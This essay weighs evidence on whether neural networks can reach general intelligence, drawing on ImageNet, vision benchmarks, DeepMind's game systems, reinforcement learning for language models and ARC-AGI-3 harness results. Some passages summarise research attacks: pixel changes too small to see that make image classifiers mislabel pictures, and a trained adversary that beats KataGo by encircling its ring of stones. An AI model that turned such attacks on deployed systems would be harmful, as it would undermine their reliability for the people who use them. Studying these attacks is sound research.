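The second layer applies its own filters to the results of the first, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Between layers the network usually shrinks the grid, for example by keeping only the largest of every four neighbouring values, so units in later layers cover more of the picture. The last layer gives each label i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = e^sᵢ / Σⱼ e^sⱼ. If the labels "dog", "wolf" and "cat" score 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities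 are about 87%, 12% and 2%.

ImageNet was an annual competition in which programs learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into a thousand categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph and was wrong only if none matched the label. In 2012 a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which used older methods, had 26.2%. Networks won every year after that, with error rates of about 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015.

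For the human comparison, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 images and labelled 1,500 more. He got 5.1% wrong, and by 2015 networks seemed to have overtaken people. A second person, who had practised less, got 12% wrong. But the task was odd for people. The test included about 120 dog breeds, and more than a third of Karpathy's errors involved fine distinctions. About a quarter happened because he did not realise the right category was on the list.

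The method looked general because its results carried over to other tasks. In 2014 Ali Sharif Razavian and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, left its weights unchanged, and trained a simple classifier on its outputs. The combination matched or beat specially designed systems at recognising scenes, birds and flowers. This was better evidence of generality than another ImageNet record, because nobody had trained the network for those tasks, though all of them still involved photographs.

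### What the networks had learned

A low error rate doesn't show how a network tells a dog from a cat. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues investigated this by keeping trained networks' weights fixed and adjusting the pixels of images instead, looking for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They got AlexNet to label altered pictures of a school bus and a temple, among other things, as ostriches, although people could see no difference from the originals. Many of these "adversarial examples" also fooled networks with other designs, or networks trained on different images, so the fault did not lie in one badly trained network.

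Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained in 2014 how changes too small to see could have such a large effect. If a unit has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction changes the unit's sum by εmn. With ε at 0.007, m at 0.01 and 150,528 inputs, the sum changes by about 10.5, which can easily change the network's answer. In their best-known example, a network that had classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence classified the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

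A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggests that the patterns behind adversarial examples really do distinguish categories of pictures, but that people use different patterns. They altered small training pictures so that an existing network mistook each category for another, then labelled the pictures with the network's mistakes. To a person, every label was wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 44% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

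Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than people do when identifying objects. They showed people and networks pictures in which the shape and texture came from different objects, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network. Texture is a shortcut that works well on ImageNet because a patch of fur is often enough to identify an animal.

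The researchers then retrained the same design on photographs repainted in random styles, which made texture useless, and the network chose the shape 81% of the time. The bias therefore came largely from the training data. Scaling seems to help too. In 2023 a Google vision network with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87% of the time, though it also had a different design and far more training data.

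Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) tested whether the reported accuracy would hold on 10,000 new photographs, which they collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, equivalent to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the networks hardly changed, which would be surprising if developers had merely tuned their networks to the original test.

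Much of the drop may have come from the new photographs being slightly harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of the 11.7-point drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team matched the difficulty of the two sets, which left 3.6 points unexplained. But Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues (2020) trained five people to label both sets, and they did equally well on each, while every network did worse on the new one. On categories of objects rather than living things, people beat the best network by 4 points on the old photographs and by 10 on the new. Networks had made real progress, but the claim that they had overtaken people in 2015 was premature.

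### Whether people would do better under the same conditions

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone objected to many such comparisons. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does in a particular situation. A person who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Similarly, a network and a person may give different answers because they work under different limits. The human eye cannot register the changes in a typical adversarial example, so the network is reacting to information the person never received.

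Some experiments have compared people and networks under more equal conditions. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people altered pictures for about 70 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two categories. People made more mistakes than with unaltered pictures. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone (2019) used pictures that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that networks confidently label as objects. They asked people to guess which label the network had given, and 98% of them did better than chance.

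These results weaken the argument from adversarial examples. But guessing a machine's answer is much easier than making the same mistake oneself, and altered pictures rarely fool people who have time to look. Firestone's objection is also weaker against the texture experiment. Geirhos's team showed people each picture for only a fifth of a second, and both shape and texture were plainly visible, yet people and networks still relied on different cues.

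### Percepts and concepts

In 2017 the mathematician Sarah Constantin argued that scaling up networks of this kind would not produce general intelligence. She began with logic. Someone who has seen 999 mortal men can predict from the data that the next one will be mortal, but "All men are mortal" is a claim about every man. People reason with general statements like this, so she thought a human-level AI would have to as well.

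To estimate how likely such a statement is, a system has to know what counts as a man, but it receives only pixels. It can group similar images, and Constantin called such a group a percept. A percept depends on how the data is described. If a camera that takes 128-by-128 images replaces one that takes 64-by-64 images, each image has four times as many numbers, and the old groups do not determine where the new images belong. A concept, as she used the word, still applies after this change. "Man" refers to the same people whichever camera took the picture, so general statements need concepts.

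She then argued that nobody knew how to make networks learn concepts. In her view, a neural network is a simplified probabilistic model, and researchers did not know how to handle general statements coherently even in the full models. She allowed that the simplification might make the problem easier. Large networks might also work out concepts by themselves, but she doubted it. She thought convolutional networks were good at vision because their designers had built in knowledge about images, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Expecting bigger networks to produce general intelligence by accident seemed to her like expecting enough biological data to produce a cure for cancer. She concluded that if AGI came within a hundred years or so, it would be because of a conceptual breakthrough.

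The weakest step in the argument is inferring that training will not produce a concept because nobody knows how to specify one. Nobody could specify in pixels how a husky differs from a wolf, yet training produced networks that tell them apart. One reader replied that we should ask what we would expect to see if networks did form concepts without anyone designing them to, citing, among other examples, a network that generated pictures of faces. Its developers averaged its internal numbers for faces with glasses, did the same for faces without, and used the difference to put glasses on other faces. Researchers have since found many more such concepts inside networks. Someone else objected that a concept formed for one task is useful for another only by luck.

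The first reader also suggested agreeing in advance on problems that only a system with concepts could solve, so that nobody could redefine "concept" afterwards. Language models in 2026 can apply "all men are mortal" to Socrates and recognise a man in pictures of many sizes. They have at least something like concepts, judging by Constantin's own examples.

### Basic vision in 2026

Today's leading models are multimodal, meaning they take in pictures as well as text. They divide a picture into patches, turn the patches into lists of numbers called visual tokens, and process these along with the words. Their abilities are uneven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Google model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1% of the time.

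*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that children have before they can read, such as following a line through a tangle, spotting the odd one out and counting stacked blocks. Adults got 94.1% of the 388 questions right, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%. On counting blocks, adults made no mistakes and no model got more than 20.5%. The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to groups of children. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

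Chen and colleagues think that many of these failures come from turning shapes into words. A person follows a curve by eye, but a model describes its route ("curves down, then left") and takes the wrong branch at a crossing. Within one family of models, going from 8 billion to 235 billion weights raised the score only from 13.1% to 22.2%, so the researchers suggested that better vision may require changes in design or training.

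In *ResVision*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) resized each picture according to how much fine detail it contained, without retraining the model. Resizing adds no information, but it raised the BabyVision score of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 from 55.1% to 74.1%. When the model could also zoom in on parts of the picture while still seeing the whole, it reached 80.8%. These gains support people who expect modest improvements to be enough. They also lend some support to Constantin's camera example, because a person's answers would hardly depend so much on the size of the picture. But the explanation seems to be that the models lose fine detail when they turn pictures into tokens, which is a problem with percepts more than with concepts.

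Firestone's distinction also helps in interpreting a study by Zhan and colleagues, who gave another model strips containing 6 to 20 objects. When there was more than one object per visual token, the model never gave the right count, but a simple classifier trained on the same tokens got every count right. The information had therefore reached the model, which failed to use it. This doesn't show that the model had a hidden ability to count, because the classifier needed labelled examples to learn how to extract the count from the tokens.

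Models score lower on other recent tests. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them, even though a question counted as solved if any one of three attempts was right. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. These figures exaggerate the overall gap between models and people, because the researchers removed questions that models reliably answered. If a model can answer 950 out of 1,000 everyday questions and the researchers remove 900 of those 950, its score falls from 95% to 50% though its ability hasn't changed. The test is therefore more useful for identifying where models fail than for estimating how often they fail in ordinary use.

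*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the inferences people make from a scene, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People scored 93.1% and Astra 53.6%, up from 30.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had rejected questions that needed only sharp eyesight, but they still attributed 53% of the models' failures to perception and only 5% to faulty reasoning. So perception remains an unsolved problem, though it seemed solved in 2015 and models are improving at it quickly.

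### A four-year-old's visual data

LeCun thinks the problem begins with what models learn from, so he compares their training text with what a four-year-old has seen. According to a November 2026 report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he estimates that a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly words), or 60 to 90 terabytes at three bytes each. He rounds this to 100 terabytes, the same as his total for the child, and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

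The calculation shows that text is only a small part of the data available in the world. But the two totals are about the same, so the child has no real advantage in quantity. Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn, both because video is so repetitive and because people wrote the text to record what they thought worth knowing. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour, even in fast typing or gaming, reflects only about ten bits of information a second. At that rate, a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure.

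Children blind from birth pose a more serious problem for the argument. They learn to talk and reason without visual data, so vision can't be necessary for general intelligence. LeCun could reply that they still learn about the physical world by touching things and moving around, which a text-only model cannot do. But the leading models of 2026 no longer train only on text, so even if his conclusion is right, it does not rule them out.

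There is no shortage of video either. At the often-quoted rate of 500 hours a minute, people upload 16,000 hours to YouTube in about half an hour. LeCun's better argument is about how to learn from it. He said in June 2026 that data from cameras and other sensors is messier and harder to predict than language, and so needs a different approach, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). One could test this by training his kind of network and an ordinary multimodal model on the same video and seeing which is better at counting blocks and following lines. That would be more informative than the byte counts, which cannot settle whether he is right.

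## Game playing as evidence

Networks learned to recognise photographs from labels people had supplied. A program learning a game needs no labels, because the score shows how well it is playing, and it can produce more data by playing again. Between 2013 and 2019 DeepMind developed a series of game-playing systems, the last of which learned chess, Go and Atari games without human examples or being given the rules. Many people took these systems as a sign that the same methods would lead to general intelligence.

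### From Atari to MuZero

DeepMind's Atari player took in the last four frames of a game and estimated, for each joystick action, the points still to come if the program took that action. Training improved these estimates by comparing them with later ones. Suppose the network's estimate for "left" is 5. The program moves left and scores 1 point, and the network's estimate for the best action in the new position is 6. A better estimate for "left" is then 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, where the 0.99 makes later points count slightly less. Training therefore shifts the weights to move the estimate from 5 towards 6.94. After millions of such steps, even actions that lead to points only much later have high estimates.

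Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues tested a first version of their game-playing network on seven games in 2013 and a better one on 49 games in 2015. They used the same design and settings for all 49 games but trained a separate network for each, on about 38 days of play. On 29 of the games, their networks reached at least 75% of the score of a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. The network for Montezuma's Revenge scored nothing. In that game, the player has to climb ladders and jump over a skull to fetch a key before earning any points. Random play almost never gets that far, so the network had no reward to learn from.

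AlphaGo combined neural networks with search. One network predicted which moves a strong player would make, another estimated who would win from a given position, and the search used both to explore only the more promising lines of play. According to *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024), which argues that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, AlphaGo first learned from 30 million moves in 160,000 human games. It then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Go programs had been stuck at a strong amateur level for years, and experts had expected the best human players to keep beating them for at least another decade, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026).

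AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became famous. It was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, a move that Go teachers tell children to play only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who led the project, says some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals now consider it reasonable.

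AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, started with the rules of Go and random weights. It learned by repeating a loop:

1. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search looks ahead from the position 1,600 times. Each time, it follows moves that have turned out well so far, or that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. At the end of each line, the network estimates who will win, and the search adds this estimate to the record of every move on the way.
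3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one, and plays on in this way, against itself, until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the proportions from the search, and its estimates of the winner come closer to the actual result. The loop then starts again with the improved network.

In step 2, the search picks the move a with the highest value of Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + N(a)). Here Q(a) is the average estimate recorded for the move, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 10%. The search starts with A, but it finds a strong reply that lowers A's average, and 1,200 of the 1,600 lines go through B. The network's new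 target for B is 1,200/1,600, or 75%. The loop works because the network and the search together choose better moves than the network alone, so the network always has a somewhat stronger player to imitate.

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. At two hours a game, a person playing nonstop would need about 1,100 years to play that many games. A larger network trained for 40 days. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Silver says that AlphaGo Zero found all the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. He says it later replaced some of them with its own sequences, which top players now study.

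AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and shogi as well as Go, again with a separate network for each game. Its search used the rules of the game to work out what position each move would lead to, but MuZero did not need to be given the rules. One network turned the current position into a list of numbers, and another predicted the next list and any reward after each possible action, so the search could run on predictions. The lists only had to capture whatever helped to predict rewards, good moves and the winner, not the whole board or screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games.

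| System | What DeepMind supplied | Play used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Atari player (2015) | Screen and score | About 38 days for each game |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules and 160,000 human games | Those games and about 30 million against itself |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules | 4.9 million games in three days; 29 million in the 40-day run |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Rules | 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi, 140 million of Go |
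| MuZero (2019) | Legal moves and results, or screen and score | On Atari, 20 billion frames for each game, or about ten and a half years |

These quantities have since fallen. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, beat the median human score on a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson inferred

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated how AI would develop. Yudkowsky thought one project with a good design could quickly overtake everyone else. Hanson expected slower progress spread over many companies, because he thought AI would need much accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts. In October 2017, they disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero implied for that debate.

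In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded everything people had learned about Go over the centuries, and the program had become stronger and simpler. He took this to show that the need for accumulated knowledge had not slowed AI down in this case. He also noted that within about two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional in an even game to being far better than any human, and that no program had needed to redesign itself to get there. He granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but replied that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days.

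Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Programs sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression makes better predictions from data than most experts. None of these tools had brought AGI close, because most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and managing the complications is most of the work. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a valuable new tool and expected more to come. But he had never claimed that people had already found all the simple tools, so finding another was hardly evidence against his view. He thought the complexity of the most broadly capable systems would be better evidence.

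Later evidence favours Yudkowsky on design, by Hanson's own test. The most broadly capable systems of 2026 are language models, whose core is simple and much the same for law, cooking and programming. But the first broadly capable systems depended mainly on accumulated human knowledge, which they learned from text and which AlphaGo Zero did not need. They absorbed this knowledge much faster than Hanson's picture of specialised companies would suggest.

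### Small changes and strange opponents

In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious used standard reinforcement learning to train a neural network on their own version of Breakout until it played well, then tested it on slightly different versions without further training. When the paddle was a little higher, a change that a good human player would hardly notice, the network's average score fell to 0.6. The researchers' own system, which learned explicit rules of cause and effect between objects, scored 41.4. With an unbreakable wall in the middle of the screen, the network scored 9.6 and the researchers' system scored 35.2.

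The comparison favors the rule-learning system, which received a list of the objects on the screen instead of having to find them among the pixels. But the collapse in the network's performance doesn't depend on the comparison. The network had learned which actions worked on one particular screen, and very little about balls and paddles in general.

More varied training helps, as it does with texture in photographs. Karl Cobbe and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. Networks trained on more levels did better on new ones, but even after training on 16,000 levels they did noticeably worse on new levels than on familiar ones. A child needs far fewer levels to understand a platform game.

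Sublime describes a similar limit in AlphaStar, which DeepMind built for the strategy game StarCraft II and trained on the equivalent of 200 years of play. It could at first play only one of the game's three races, and it could not adapt to maps it had not trained on, though human beginners have no trouble with unfamiliar maps. DeepMind later trained a separate network for each race, and all three ranked above 99.8% of active players. This made AlphaStar better at StarCraft but didn't show that it could adapt to a change without more training.

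A more surprising weakness turned up in Go. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free program that builds on AlphaGo Zero's method and is stronger than any human. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so the attacker could play it as often as necessary. The attacker first won by exploiting a technicality in the scoring rules, and many Go players did not accept these wins as real. After the researchers closed that loophole, the attacker learned another way to win.

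A player captures stones in Go by occupying every empty point next to them. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late, and loses a large part of the board. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo looked at ten million positions before each move. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

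Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried three repairs. They trained KataGo on positions from the attack, alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. Each repair worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80 to 90% of their games against each repaired program.

Doubters can fairly conclude that a program may play better than any human and still not have learned what every club player knows, that a surrounded ring of stones is in danger. But the program faced a harder test than people do. Nobody has played millions of games against a human expert whose memory is wiped after each one, and anyone who did might find odd weaknesses in people too. Still, a human professional would probably lose to this trick only once or twice, while a program with fixed weights keeps losing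 to it.

### What games have that most work does not

The rules of a game stay fixed while the program learns, so what worked in the first game still works in the millionth. The program can also play millions of practice games at little expense. A company can't launch a product five million times to find out which launch goes best, or go back to the day before a failed launch and try again. Games also end with a clear result, while people who run a school or a hospital disagree about what a good result would be and may not know for years whether they achieved it.

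Each of DeepMind's systems depended on all of these conditions. MuZero did not need anyone to supply the rules, but the rules had to stay the same through years of play. The systems are therefore strong evidence that neural networks can learn any skill that offers the same conditions. They are weak evidence about the other things people do, unless developers can create those conditions elsewhere or find a method that doesn't need them.

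### From games to language models

Developers of language models adopted reinforcement learning from game-playing programs almost unchanged. Those programs had seemed like a side branch of AI research for several years, because language models became useful by predicting text. In 2017 OpenAI published PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm it had tested on 49 Atari games and on simulated robots. OpenAI used PPO for the Dota 2 program that beat top players, and in 2022 used it to train a language model to give answers that people preferred, a method it also used for ChatGPT. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, later simplified PPO and used the simpler version to train a model to reason.

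DeepSeek's January 2025 report describes how this worked for the model R1-Zero. The model tries a maths problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt gets a score of (r − m)/s, where r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, m is the average for the group and s is its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the words in attempts with positive scores more likely and the words in the other attempts less likely. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. On a competition for American school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its solutions grew longer as it began to check its own steps and try other approaches.

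Game playing was therefore a step towards today's systems, and critics who dismissed Atari and Go as dead ends were wrong about where reinforcement learning would lead. One test of how much it added is ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. From 2020 to early 2024, developers made language models more than 10,000 times larger, by the measure used in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), but the best scores by any method stayed at around 34%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason with reinforcement learning, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computation per puzzle.

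But training on text mattered at least as much. R1-Zero started from a model that had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so it solved some problems from the start. A network with random weights would almost never get a reward. If it chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. The Atari player had the same problem with Montezuma's Revenge, but R1-Zero avoided it because of its training on text. Text also gave the model nearly all its breadth, because reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't teach a model what a lease is or how to comfort someone.

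In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities. They compared models before and after training, allowing each up to several hundred attempts at a problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when allowed many. This suggests that training had mostly made the models choose more reliably among solutions they could already produce. The same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found that much longer training on more varied problems did lead to solutions that the original model never found. Companies have since greatly increased this kind of training, so the second finding is probably the better guide to the models of 2026.

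AlphaGo's other half, the search, has had less success. DeepSeek tried a similar search but gave it up, because there are far more ways to continue a text than to continue a game of Go, and because it was hard to train a network to judge a half-finished solution. Search has worked in formal mathematics, where a program checks every step of a proof. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used AlphaZero's method on such proofs, helped reach a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

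These successes came on tasks that resemble games. A mathematical problem with a known answer has fixed rules and a clear result, and a model can try it as often as the developers can afford. The same is true of writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. Developers have extended reinforcement learning to new tasks largely by making those tasks more like games. How much further they can extend it depends on how much work they can treat in the same way.

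### Unfamiliar games in 2026

People can work out how to play a game they have never seen, and by 2026 language models sometimes could too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that a user had GPT-5.6 Sol complete a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. This comes close to what Baumann said in 2018 he would find ground-breaking, a program that plays many games well after training on only one. But GPT-5.6 Sol's training included a great deal of text about games, and may have included practice on many of them.

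The ARC-AGI tests are designed to control for this. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the second series of grid puzzles. By July 2026, language models had nearly mastered that series. The third, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games without instructions. People solved all of them without preparation.

A score of 30% on ARC-AGI-3 is much closer to ordinary human play than it sounds. For each level, the score is the ratio of the actions a person needed to the actions the program needed, squared and capped at 100%. A program that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%, not 10%. That person was originally the second best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only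 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the strict formula and strong reference player would also lead to a low score.

The best model at the test's launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder. Semafor reported that Chollet said around that time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Later models scored 0.43% (GPT-5.5), 1.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol). In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto extrapolated from this trend, half in jest, and concluded that models would master the test by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

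### Two harnesses

All these scores come from the official "harness", the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize kept it simple so that the scores would reflect the model's ability and not the ingenuity of the people who built the software. With a harness that researchers had designed by hand, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on one they didn't.

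In July OpenAI objected that the official harness also held its models back by discarding their private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its earlier moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted part with a summary, as it does in its own products. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output. Chollet replied that harnesses made for the test were still unacceptable, but that general settings open to every customer were fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

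ARC Prize has since published both kinds of result. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only notes that it chooses to write, and allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of "reasoning effort", which sets how much a model reasons before acting:

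| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes the last row. With OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum effort on the Standard harness. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% on one harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the other.

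The second point is right, but the headline goes too far. The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test with much the same memory features, so most of the gap between that and 99.9% must come from the model, even allowing for the different sets of games. The Provider Adapter score is the better guide to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, since a person who forgot every plan after each move would play badly too. But ARC Prize has a point that an AGI should manage with the Standard harness. A model that is free to write its own notes should be able to record what it needs, and Astra often did not.

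### How much the new scores show

Before the launch, ARC Prize, which designed the test, expected that even if models came to solve the games, they would need many more actions than people to find out how a game worked. Astra instead used about half as many actions per level as the median player. It learned new games during play with its weights unchanged, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to learn Go. A method leading nowhere near AGI would have been unlikely to produce this sort of result.

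The games may no longer have been entirely unfamiliar. The test games are private, but the format and 25 sample games have been public since March, so developers could have trained their models on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes this as a plausible but unproven explanation for part of Claude Opus 5's gain. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar elements before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This is a milder form of the Breakout result. A comparable private test of Astra would be better evidence than another record on ARC-AGI-3.

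While playing, Astra also wrote compact notes in its own algebra-like shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this a vindication of his long campaign for symbolic world models, but added that nobody knows how robust the ability is and that he expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. Supporters of neural networks can answer that people also do algebra on paper with a brain made of neurons, and that they had hoped for a network that learns to use symbols by itself. OpenAI has said little about how Astra works, so it is hard to tell whether engineers built in anything symbolic.

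Other companies soon caught up. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. These scores are probably more comparable with Astra's 99.9% than with its 62.7%. The smaller models on the list did far worse on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% on the original grid puzzles but 2.82% on the games, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 2.55%. Skill at the puzzles evidently doesn't carry over to the games by itself, though both are meant to test the same general ability.

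It is even less clear that skill at the games carries over to work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* defends the test on the grounds that real tasks also involve novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. If these were most of what real tasks demand, a model that handles the games better than the typical person should do office work about as well. Astra completed 41.4% of AutomationBench, the test of multi-step workflows. Office work may need abilities that the games don't test, or Astra may have had more practice at games than with the software in those workflows.

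## Abilities that neural networks are said to lack

Critics of neural networks suggest several abilities that office work might need and that games don't test. They most often mention learning from few examples, recombining familiar parts in new ways, learning on the job, and having original ideas. Some critics say only that today's models are bad at these things. Others say that networks lack these abilities by nature, so more training won't help. A single network with one of these abilities would refute the stronger claim about that ability.

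### Learning from few examples

A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little experience to reach a given level of skill. Some people argue that neural networks are inherently inefficient because each training example can shift the weights only slightly. A large shift would spoil what the network had learned from other examples, so they say it needs a great many examples to learn anything.

The usual evidence that neural networks need more data than people do is a comparison with children. *Cargo Cult AI*, an article in Communications of the ACM from the time of GPT-4, says that an average child may hear 45 million words by age five. Google's language model BERT (2018) trained on 3.3 billion tokens and went over them more than 40 times, for a total about 3,000 times the child's. The DeepSeek model that became R1-Zero trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 330,000 times the child's total.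 Language models became far more capable in the six years between BERT and the DeepSeek model, but the gap in data grew more than a hundredfold.

These totals exaggerate the difference, because language models also learn to do things a five-year-old can't, such as draft contracts and write programs in a dozen languages. In 2023 Alex Warstadt and colleagues ran a fairer comparison called BabyLM, a contest in which developers could train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. The winning design beat models trained on trillions of words on tests of grammar and comprehension, though it needed many passes over the same text, which children don't get. Still, language models evidently use much of their training data to learn about the world and need far less to learn grammar.

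A child also doesn't start from nothing, so perhaps we should count evolution as part of the child's experience. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each take up about 900 times as much space. Evolution therefore can't have given children many facts, but it could have given them a good way of learning and some useful expectations, such as that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

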